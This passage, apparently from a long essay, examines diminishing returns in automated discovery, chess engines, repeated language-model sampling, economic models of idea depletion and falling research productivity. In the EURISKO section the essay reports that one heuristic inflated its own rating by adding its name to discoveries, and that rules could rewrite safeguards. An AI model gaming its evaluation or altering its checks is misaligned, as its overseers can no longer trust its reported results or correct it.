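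The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Most other entrants had about twenty large ships. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, and EURISKO designed a different fleet, made up of fast ships without armour, which won in 1982.

Lenat acknowledges that EURISKO mostly found loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Few human players had explored these rules closely, and most designed their fleets by analogy with real warfare. EURISKO had an advantage in this game because it lacked the common sense to reject absurd designs.

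Even here, EURISKO began to run out of things to try. In one run, it gave Traveller its own task list, but the list shrank, and after some days EURISKO merged it back into its general list for games. New tournament rules got the work going again. They made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but most of EURISKO's general lessons about the game still held. One was that the best value for a feature is usually near an extreme but not at it. This lesson quickly led to a ship that played a key part in the 1982 fleet.

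EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It spent about 500 hours on the same areas AM had worked in, explored another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, including one that recommended looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it. But none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, which was the kind of heuristic AM had lacked. Lenat suggests that either so many great minds had worked on elementary mathematics that little remained for such simple methods to find, or EURISKO stored its mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a form. The results do not settle which explanation is correct.

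EURISKO did better in chip design, a young field. It found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, though the chip work took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was useful. Lenat thought the task would have been out of reach in the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion.

EURISKO's ability to change itself caused problems. One of its first heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat discovered that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could alter any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to make a small part of it impossible for them to change. Another new heuristic was to delete all heuristics that the program had written. EURISKO happened to delete that one early on. The program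 could improve its rules to some extent, but its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled its own search always led to bugs.

### How much of it was Lenat?

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized artificial intelligence research for producing impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and used Lenat's first program, also called AM, as an example. They found the program's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance, and argued that other researchers cannot build on such work.

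The thesis partly supports this complaint. *Evaluating AM* acknowledges that many of the 243 heuristics were not separate pieces of code, because Lenat had merged them into larger ones. That made it hard to record what each heuristic contributed. Removing a few at a time to see the effect would have taken an hour or two of computing for each combination, and there were far too many to try. So the claim that AM stopped for lack of heuristics is the informed opinion of the person who knew the program best, and the geometry experiment supports it, but Lenat never tested it systematically.

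Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They still held that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. But they now gave much more of the credit for its successes to the way it represented concepts, and asked where the meaning of those concepts lies. This seems to concede part of the criticism. If the choice of LISP accounted for much of AM's success, a reader of the original account could easily have given the heuristics too much credit.

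For example, AM produced lists of Ts, which Lenat named "Numbers". In Haase's view, Lenat's naming also connected a list of five Ts to the general idea of all collections of five things, which AM never represented. AM's discoveries were fairly easy to reach. According to Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, multiplication was only one small code change away from AM's starting point and divisors were five away, so an exhaustive search would have found both eventually. Haase gives AM more credit for defining numbers and for picking out the primes as interesting.

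All the discoveries in Lenat's thesis came from runs of AM that he did not guide. *Evaluating AM* estimates that a user who already knew a good direction could have made AM two or three times faster by guiding it. But AM couldn't develop its best couple of concepts, so Lenat finished those by hand.

Lenat guided EURISKO throughout its work. The fleet designs took 1,300 hours of computing, and each morning, after about 12 hours of it, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those that seemed good. That comes to about a hundred inspections. Lenat took about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, gave EURISKO the other 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is an impression, since there was no run without the inspections to compare with. Because the program and Lenat searched together, the Traveller victories don't show how long EURISKO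 would have kept improving by itself.

According to Haase, heuristics that improve heuristics did not appear to have sustained AM's kind of discovery, as Lenat had originally hoped they would. More general rules, which worked across many fields, sustained it instead. But Haase still expected a growing search to need some way of examining and adjusting its own methods, because the advice that works at one stage stops working at the next. Haase tried to build both the general rules and this self-adjustment into a program called Cyrano.

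The computer scientist Dietterich wrote on the discussion network Usenet that AM was a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure for the field, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and failed. This is a little harsh on Lenat, who spent years on the question, a persistence that Haase considered unusual in artificial intelligence. But what survives from AM is mostly Lenat's own reflections, which are a poor substitute for experiments by other people.

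### Chess, where the computer and the program can vary separately

Chess provides much better measurements, because programs can play each other thousands of times. The usual scale is the *Elo rating*. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 70 points therefore means a score of about 60%, and a lead of 500 means about 95%.

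Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that when one chess program gets exponentially more computing power, the number of moves it can look ahead grows linearly, and its rating seems to as well. Chess programmers have traditionally put the gain at about 70 points per doubling of speed. Returns diminish because each doubling takes more additional computing power than the last for the same gain. If the first 70 points require one extra computer, the next 70 require two more, and the 70 after that require four more.

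Better programs raised chess ratings without more computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky compares it with Deep Rybka 3, a later program rated 3,202 that ran on an ordinary desktop processor at 2.4 billion operations a second. At 70 points per doubling of computing power, Deep Blue would have needed about 140 times as much to gain those 500 points, but Rybka used only about a fifth of what Deep Blue had. The improvement in software was therefore equivalent to roughly a 700-fold increase in hardware. That figure is very approximate, because Rybka's rating came from games between computers and may not be strictly comparable with Deep Blue's, and operations per second are a crude way to compare such different machines.

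The 70-point rule no longer seems to hold for the strongest programs. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program Stockfish played 100 games against a copy of itself that had half as much time, and finished only 14 points ahead. Under the Elo formula, that is a score of 52 out of 100, so a few different results would have changed the gap a lot. According to the article, similar experiments by others also show that the gains from more computing level off at high levels of computing and are much larger at very low ones.

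Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, goes further and puts the gain from doubling at almost nothing for today's top programs, though this is a remark on a computer-chess forum and comes with no measurements. Blass also guesses that doubling would help more in a version of chess without draws. Part of the flattening may well come from the rating scale, because two programs that hardly ever lose will draw nearly every game between them, and their ratings will stay close even if one is the better player.

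Programmers have meanwhile continued to find improvements. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. If doubling the time adds about 14 points, that gain is equivalent to more than three doublings. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different conditions. Still, the gain would be hard to explain if the flattening meant that chess programs could not get much better.

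### Asking a language model 250 times

Language models allow a similar comparison between more effort and a better searcher. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled many solutions to each problem from the same model, on several kinds of task. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solved.

One test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250, so a single attempt had greatly understated what it could do. With 250 attempts, this older model also beat the best single-attempt result by any system at the time, which was 43%. Language models have improved enormously since 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but the way the success rate rose with more attempts is still informative.

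Going from 1 attempt to 250 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added about five percentage points on average. Brown and colleagues often found a similar pattern, with coverage rising by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts doubled. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, coverage would have risen much faster, reaching about 97% after 20 attempts. The problems must therefore have differed widely in difficulty, as they did in the data of Schaeffer and colleagues.

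The figures for 1 and 250 attempts don't determine how many more problems the model would have solved with more attempts. If coverage kept rising by five points per doubling, the model would need about 20 times as many attempts to solve half of the remaining problems. If the unsolved share instead followed a power law through the same two figures, the model would need about 370 times as many. The five-point gains must eventually shrink because coverage can't exceed 100%, and they will shrink much sooner if many of the remaining problems were impossible for this model.

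The older model scored 15.9% with one attempt, while the best system of the day scored 43%. At five points per doubling of attempts, the older model would have needed about 40 attempts to catch up. On this test, the better system therefore raised the score as much as a 40-fold increase in attempts would have, much as a better chess program could match the gain from a faster computer. Whether it is more economical to make more attempts or use a better model depends on what an attempt costs and how hard it is to make a better model.

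The value of repeated attempts also depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues note that in programming and formal proofs a computer can check each candidate automatically, so every gain in coverage is a gain in problems solved. Without such a check, the model may well produce a correct answer on the 180th of 250 attempts, but someone still has to find it. Judging solutions then becomes the bottleneck, a job Lenat did for EURISKO each morning.

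## How can breakthroughs recur if every line of search slows down?

Lenat's programs and the chess engines gained less and less from extra computing, and large improvements came when somebody changed the program. Fields of science slow down in a similar way, yet new fields and methods have kept appearing. There are several models of how both can be true. Each relies on an assumption about what replenishes the supply of possible discoveries, and some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

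### A pool that researchers empty

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet simulated a new scientific field as a list of 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has an impact and a required effort, both random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

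These researchers can see the whole list of possible discoveries, unlike a searcher who makes random attempts and keeps the best. Returns diminish because early researchers make the discoveries that are both important and easy.

The second researcher contributed 39% as much as the first, but the third contributed 79% as much as the second. These figures don't fit the exponential decline Chollet describes, in which each researcher would contribute a fixed fraction of what the one before did. At a constant 39%, the third would have contributed only 120 points.

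Total impact probably grows with the square root of total effort. Suppose researchers have taken every discovery whose impact is more than r times its effort. If they halve r, the number of discoveries taken doubles, and so does the average effort per discovery, but the average impact stays the same. Total effort therefore quadruples while total impact only doubles. With Chollet's settings, n researchers together should get about 816 × √n points. The first three would add about 816, 338 and 260 points, which is close to the simulation's results, and the tenth would add about 132. If each researcher instead added 39% as much as the one before, the tenth would add less than a fifth of a point.

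The error matters because Chollet uses the exponential decline to explain why science seems to advance steadily although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He argues that the growth in effort and the growth in difficulty cancel out, but under the square-root rule they don't. Suppose each generation has twice as many researchers as the last, starting with one. The first five generations gain roughly 820, 600, 750, 1,000 and 1,300 points, and the sixth gains the last 540. These figures allow for the square-root rule failing after about 17 researchers, when the easy discoveries have run out. In this model, progress dips early, then accelerates, then stops abruptly.

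Chollet anticipated the objection that the pool of possible discoveries doesn't stay fixed. The transistor, for example, opened up a new field of possible discoveries. He argues that new paradigms do refill the pool, but that researchers have to find those paradigms too, and the supply of them is also finite. He assumes the same exponential decline for paradigms and concludes that the supply of new discoveries grows only linearly, however fast the number of researchers grows.

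The essay offers no data to support a finite pool of paradigms, and Chollet admits that someone would have to gather it. He does give his impression that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, but even if that is right, it would fit many other models.

The premise also treats all paradigms as available from the start, though Chollet's own examples suggest otherwise, since the transistor depended on quantum physics. If each new paradigm makes m others possible on average, and m is below 1, one paradigm leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m), counting itself, which is 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. If m is above 1, the supply may never run out. The conclusion that progress must be linear at best depends on Chollet's implicit assumption that m is zero.

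### New ground and taller foragers

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a simpler picture, quoted in *Scott Alexander on the argument from low-hanging fruit*. Foragers set up a camp and gather the closest food first. Each day they must go a little further, until they need long expeditions with skilled guides to reach productive land. They can teleport home, but wolves eat anyone still out at night, so nobody can forage more than a day's walk away. The day stands for a human lifetime, and the walk can stand for the years a scientist spends learning what others already know.

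The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so if the foragers clear the same area every month, the distance to fresh food grows with the square root of time. A camp that clears everything within one kilometre in its first month will take 100 months to clear everything within ten. The walk lengthens more and more slowly, but it still takes time away from gathering. Once the bare ground extends a full day's walk from camp, these foragers can gather no more, although plenty of food remains further out.

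Alexander draws five predictions from this. Early scientists should make more and larger discoveries, make them at younger ages, and more often be amateurs. These trends should be slower for the most brilliant scientists and should not apply in fields that earlier generations could not have worked in. Benjamin Jones's estimate that leading innovators began innovating at older ages over the twentieth century fits the prediction about age.

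Progress can restart when a new ability or a new field makes more problems easy to solve. The first person with a rare ability can quickly solve problems that nobody else could, but a second person with the same ability finds fewer left. An instrument such as a microscope gives a new ability to everyone who uses it, so it leads to more discoveries, but the problems it makes solvable also run out sooner. A new field gives people of ordinary ability easy problems again, like those the first researchers found in older fields.

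The prediction about new fields is the most useful of the five, but it can easily become circular. If we call a field new because young amateurs are making big discoveries in it, the prediction can't be wrong. To test it, we would have to identify new fields some other way, such as by the date an instrument became available, and then check who made the discoveries.

Alexander's model also takes new fields as given. It predicts what happens once somebody finds one, but not how often to expect such finds.

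### Discoveries as ingredients

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argues that breakthroughs can recur because every success adds to the stock of ideas that can be combined into new ones, much as a plant-breeding station produces new varieties by crossing existing plants. His example is Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of the light-bulb apparatus before finding one that worked as a filament. The bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

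Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* shows how quickly this can build up. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of the pairs are good, they yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more. The next three rounds add roughly 110, 280 and 1,300 ideas, and the one after that adds nearly 16,000. The success rate stays at 1% throughout, so progress speeds up only because there are more pairs to try.

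Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine and modify existing goods by a process that has not changed for at least 200,000 years, yet it is certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. The model shows that a long stall can occur without a special cause and end without people becoming cleverer. It is less convincing as an account of the actual Industrial Revolution, because the date of the takeoff depends on how often combinations succeed. With other settings, the model would fit a revolution in the year 800 equally well.

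Counting ideas also ignores their quality. As Clancy points out, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle, and hardly anyone cared about having two sources of light. Charles Jones describes a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum that accounts for quality but leaves out combinations. As in Evenson and Kislev's model, only the best of many random draws counts. Kortum lets the number of draws grow exponentially, for example because the number of researchers does, and assumes that the quality of the draws has a Pareto tail. The best result then improves at a constant percentage rate, equal to the growth rate of the draws divided by the Pareto exponent. If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year and the exponent is 2, technology improves by 2% a year.

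In this model each researcher finds fewer and fewer improvements, but the growing number of researchers exactly makes up for it. After K draws, the next one has about a 1/K chance of being the best yet. The following year has 0.04 × K draws, so the expected number of improvements is 0.04, however large K is. An economy with a million separate products would have about 40,000 improvements every year. With a Pareto tail, each improvement is proportional to the previous best, so a constant flow is enough for exponential growth. With an exponential tail, each would add only a fixed amount, and the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

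Jones combines Kortum's draws with Weitzman's combinations. If a recipe can either include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. With an exponential tail of mean 1, the expected best rises with the logarithm of the number of draws, which gives these results:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected best recipe |
|---|---|---|
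| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |

Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. Recipes get exponentially rarer as quality rises, but the number of possible recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, so each new ingredient adds about 0.69 to the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, technology eventually does too, and Jones no longer needs to assume a Pareto tail.

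The shape of the tail still matters. With a normal distribution, going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the best recipe from about 3.2 to 4.9, and the long-run growth rate is half that with an exponential tail. With some thinner tails, the best recipe improves by only a fixed amount each year. With thicker ones, including Kortum's Pareto, growth accelerates without limit. Jones has replaced a strong assumption with a weaker one, but steady growth still requires a tail within a certain range.

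The number of researchers also has to keep growing. In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients grows in the long run at a percentage rate proportional to population growth, so with a constant number of researchers that rate would decline towards zero.

Some evidence supports the idea that breakthroughs recur through new combinations of existing technologies. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades. More than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

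Jones also has a test that separates the two models. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas. In Jones's model, each new idea makes only a small improvement, so growth requires more and more of them. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours Jones's model. But Chollet objects that patent counts measure how many people work in a field, and this seems right for ordinary patents and publications. The count of breakthrough patents is better evidence if the standard for a breakthrough has stayed the same.

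A weaker point in both models is the assumption that draws are independent. Two recipes that share 19 of their 20 ingredients will often be good or bad for the same reasons. As with the casino guesses, repeated attempts can add little when they share the same errors, so a million overlapping recipes may be worth far fewer than a million independent tries.

### When there is too much to test

Most combinations are useless. Jones repeats a story in which the economist George Akerlof, at an early seminar on these calculations, asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". AM's operation for inserting "true" or "false" into an object would be one example. We can generate more than enough possible ideas, but somebody has to find out which are worth having. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is eventually limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

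Clancy supposes that testing each pair of ideas in the earlier example costs $1 million. The whole output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough for the round with 1.6 million new pairs, but not for the next round, which has 153 million. From then on, growth depends on how much the economy can spend on testing, and extra ideas make no difference. Part of the income from each success pays for more tests, so technology and the economy can keep growing at a steady rate, but no longer explosively.

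The same limit is more damaging in Jones's model. If a laboratory adds one ingredient a year and can test a million recipes a year, it keeps up for 20 years, and its best recipe reaches 14.4. The 21st ingredient brings slightly over a million new recipes, the 22nd brings two million, and the laboratory never catches up. Over the next ten years its best rises by about 2.4, to 16.8, whereas it would have risen by 6.9 if the laboratory could have tested every recipe.

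Clancy notes that progress would slow even if the testing budget grew exponentially, because with a thin tail the number of tests needed for each improvement grows faster than exponentially. The steady growth Jones describes therefore depends on researchers being able to sort through the possibilities at no cost and test only the promising ones. Clancy compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of discovery, in which useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind.

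Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose model Clancy also describes, assume that researchers get worse at this kind of sorting as the number of possible combinations grows. Progress in their model slows but doesn't stop. They doubt that AI can remove the limit, because for any system, however capable, there is some number of ideas whose combinations it could not search efficiently. Clancy notes that just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

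That number alone doesn't determine how hard the search is. There are more than a billion trillion ways to fill a 15-letter crossword entry, and solvers manage because they consider hardly any of them. Success depends on how well a searcher can tell where good combinations are likely to be, and so on how regular the subject is and how much the searcher knows about it. But a searcher of fixed ability will presumably reach a point where they can no longer tell, and by the same argument, nobody can make up for this by checking every combination.

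### Curves on top of curves

A series of S-curves can also reconcile the two patterns. An *S-curve* is a path of progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea that technology advances through a series of these curves, with a new one taking over as the last flattens out. *Isolated narratives of progress* describes a version in which many sectors rise at different speeds at the same time. In this version, overall progress can seem to pause while the sectors are still too weakly connected to speed each other up.

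To predict total progress, we need to know how high the next curve will be and when it will start. The shape of the individual curves is almost no help. Suppose a new curve begins every 20 years and each one eventually adds 100 units. Progress then averages five units a year, indefinitely. If each curve is twice as high as the last, progress is exponential, at about 3.5% a year. If each is half as high as the last, the total can never exceed 200 units, even though new curves keep arriving. All three cases consist of S-curves, and in their early decades they could be hard to tell apart.

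Hanson's sequence of growth modes, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, is based on measurements, though those for the distant past are very rough. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Hanson argues that growth was fairly steady within each era because innovators used up the easy ideas while a larger economy let people explore more ideas in total. Then a very rare kind of innovation raised the growth rate.

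Most breakthroughs don't change the growth rate of world output. Hanson counts writing and computers among those that didn't, and notes that no single technology visibly affected world output between 1950 and 2003. A breakthrough can therefore transform its own field without noticeably changing the world total.

The last two transitions between modes made growth roughly 250 and 60 times faster. Hanson estimates that another transition of the same kind would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing the current 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

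The trouble is that we can draw such a series of S-curves through almost any history after the fact. Each curve has a height, a midpoint and a steepness, so four curves give us twelve numbers to adjust, which is usually more than we need to fit a rising line with a few pauses. We also choose what to measure and where one curve stops and the next begins.

This freedom affects Hanson's forecast of the next transition. The economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so a transition may be overdue. But Hanson also compares the industrial era with an earlier era of brain growth, which had 16 doublings, and that comparison puts the next transition around 2075.

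Hanson acknowledges most of this. He calls the earliest eras very speculative and says we would be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue, though also foolish to ignore the ones we see. That seems reasonable, but two fairly well-documented transitions are very little evidence. They show that growth rates have jumped before after staying steady for thousands of years, but not how often this happens. Hanson also says that we do not really know how or why the Industrial Revolution arose.

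### Where the bottleneck goes next

A breakthrough in one step of research usually leaves another step as the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If an AI tool raises the number of hypotheses to fifteen, the laboratory still tests ten, and its backlog grows by five a month. It benefits only if it can pick the ten best or use the time it saves to run more tests.

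Something like this may already be happening. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This is close to what Weitzman's model predicts when ideas become easier to generate but no easier to test.

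Scientists spend part of the saved time checking what the AI produced. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall also warns that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually many frequent AI users.

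The survey relies on scientists' accounts of their own work and didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that Codreanu suspects many of them are worth considering. If so, more laboratory capacity should lead to more discoveries. But if most are poor, the backlog hides a shortage of good ideas. A fair check would be to test a random sample of the waiting hypotheses and compare their success rate with that of hypotheses from before AI.

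The size of the problem depends on how slow and expensive each test is. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the first two fields, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Gamble reports that about a quarter of the scientists in the survey said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

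Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* discusses a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which machines take over some or all of the steps of invention. Growth accelerates rapidly if machines can do every step, but if some steps still need people and are important enough, growth stays steady no matter how fast the rest become. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of analysis and ten weeks of experiments. Making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total from 20 weeks to 11, and making it instantaneous only cuts it to ten. Going faster than that requires speeding up the experiments or finding a way to need fewer of them.

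AI may also affect which problems people choose. Most scientists in the survey said it gave them more access to ideas from other disciplines, which should help with new combinations. But about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If that is typical, researchers will empty the existing pools faster and put less of their effort into finding new ones.

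## Does the rising cost of research show that ideas are running out?

If researchers are emptying the pools they know about, each further advance should take more people. Economists check this by comparing how fast a field improves with how much research goes into it. The best-known comparison is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), co-written by Charles Jones, who built the recipe model. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and it concluded that ideas are getting harder to find in every area it examined. The philosopher David Thorstad has since used the finding to argue against forecasts of explosive AI progress.

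The figure measures the cost of progress. It is harder to tell whether a shortage of ideas caused the increase, because researchers, their employers and the economy all changed over the same period.

### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. Suppose 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same. Research productivity has halved, although yields still grow by 2% a year and gain more bushels per acre each year than before. On this measure, steady exponential growth counts as falling productivity whenever research effort is rising.

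"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of male graduates. If those earnings are $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if some of the money is spent on equipment.

The measure tests an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. In the 2017 working version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That version gives these results:

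| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
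| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

It is clearer that research productivity has fallen than by how much. For chips, counting only the research most relevant to chip density gives an 8-fold decline, and a broader count gives a 26-fold one. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold decline, but this is a poor measure of the whole industry's decline because Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research.

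Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded companies, in case their other examples were unusual. They measured research output by growth in sales or other measures of company size, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample. This evidence is weaker, because a company can grow or shrink for many reasons besides its research, and because the main sample left out decades in which a company shrank.

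In the whole economy, most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, while growth fell by less than half. People often combine three claims when they say science is running out. The chip figures support only the weakest, that returns diminish. The figures for the whole economy also give some support to the second, that progress has slowed.

*Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) reviewed many other measures and found a similar split. Totals such as world output have mostly grown quickly, while measures per person or per researcher have mostly slowed. The two economists put most weight on *total factor productivity*, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. In the United States it grew by more than 2% a year between 1919 and 1948, by about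 2% until 1973, and by about 0.5% until 1995. Growth then sped up for about a decade before slowing again.

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of science, though. If a new painkiller lets more people go to work, the statistics count the extra labour but not the invention. Inventions can also take decades to spread, so a productivity slowdown may reflect research done much earlier.

### Percentages or transistors?

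The chip result depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If we instead count transistors added per researcher, productivity rose about 165,000-fold.

Scott Alexander, in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, reports that many people at a conference raised this objection with Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors. Webb answered that discoveries naturally produce percentage gains. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets 5% more fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This is a good argument for chips, but it may not apply to every field. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, asks why percentage gains should be the benchmark and adds that we should expect innovations to matter less to well-being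 as people get richer.

The medical results partly avoid the problem because they use absolute gains. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and the size of the long-run decline depends heavily on what counts as effort. From 1975 to 2006, productivity fell 4.8-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication, because the number of trials grew much faster than other cancer research.

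In the growth formula from the start of the report, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of technology makes the next 1% gain 2^β times as expensive, which is about 15% more expensive for chips and about ten times as expensive for the whole economy. By this measure, chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any area where Bloom and colleagues found a decline. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because chip density doubled more than twenty times.

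The formula also gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. Density after t years would be

(1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)^5

times its starting value, where 0.35 is the initial growth rate. By 2014 chips would have improved about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold, and they would still be improving by about 9% a year. So an 18-fold decline in research productivity is compatible with a constant workforce that continues to make large gains.

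The economy looks much worse. With a β of 3.4 and constant research effort, growth that starts at 1.5% a year falls below 0.3% after 85 years. Productivity rises by about 60% over that period, whereas it would more than triple if growth stayed at 1.5%. It never reaches a ceiling, but only because the formula doesn't include one.

### What else could make research less productive?

The simplest explanation for the decline is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Alexander compares the discovery of phosphorus in the 1670s, by a man examining his own urine, with that of element 117. The second discovery took an international collaboration, which shipped a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, bombarded it in a particle accelerator and eventually found signs that the element had existed for a few milliseconds. It was so much harder that we can explain why it took more people without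 assuming that academia has declined.

A second explanation is the *burden of knowledge*. Even if good ideas remain just as plentiful, newcomers have to learn more before they can find one. They can train for longer or specialise, but specialists then need larger teams to cover the same ground. Benjamin Jones used this to explain why innovators start their careers later and why research teams have grown. Cowen and Southwood add that doctorates take longer, scientists cite more papers, and fewer people make important contributions to several fields.

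Jones's figures suggest that the burden of knowledge is real but moderate. If researchers retire at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a career by about a fifth, from 42 years to 34. Teams that grow by 10% a decade are about 46% larger after four decades. If the extra members only supply knowledge that one person used to have, the two changes together make each result about 1.8 times as expensive. By comparison, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The burden of knowledge could also reduce productivity in ways this calculation leaves out, such as when nobody connects two fields because no specialist knows both.

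The average researcher may also be less able than before. Alexander describes an extreme version of this idea, in which a few brilliant people make all the progress and would have entered the field even if it hadn't grown. Expanding the field then adds only competent careerists, so output per person falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure a milder version. By their count, the number of American researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. To judge whether the people drawn in were less able, they looked at graduates who had recently moved into or out of research, who were probably the most evenly split between research and other work. These movers earned about 6% less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people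 who could easily have chosen either are less able than the average researcher.

Ekerdt and Wu combined this with earnings data going back to 1960 and estimated that the average ability of researchers had fallen by 49%, mainly because many more people went to college. On that estimate, the sixfold increase in researchers raised total research ability only about threefold. Unlike a shortage of ideas, this effect ends when the research share of the workforce stops growing.

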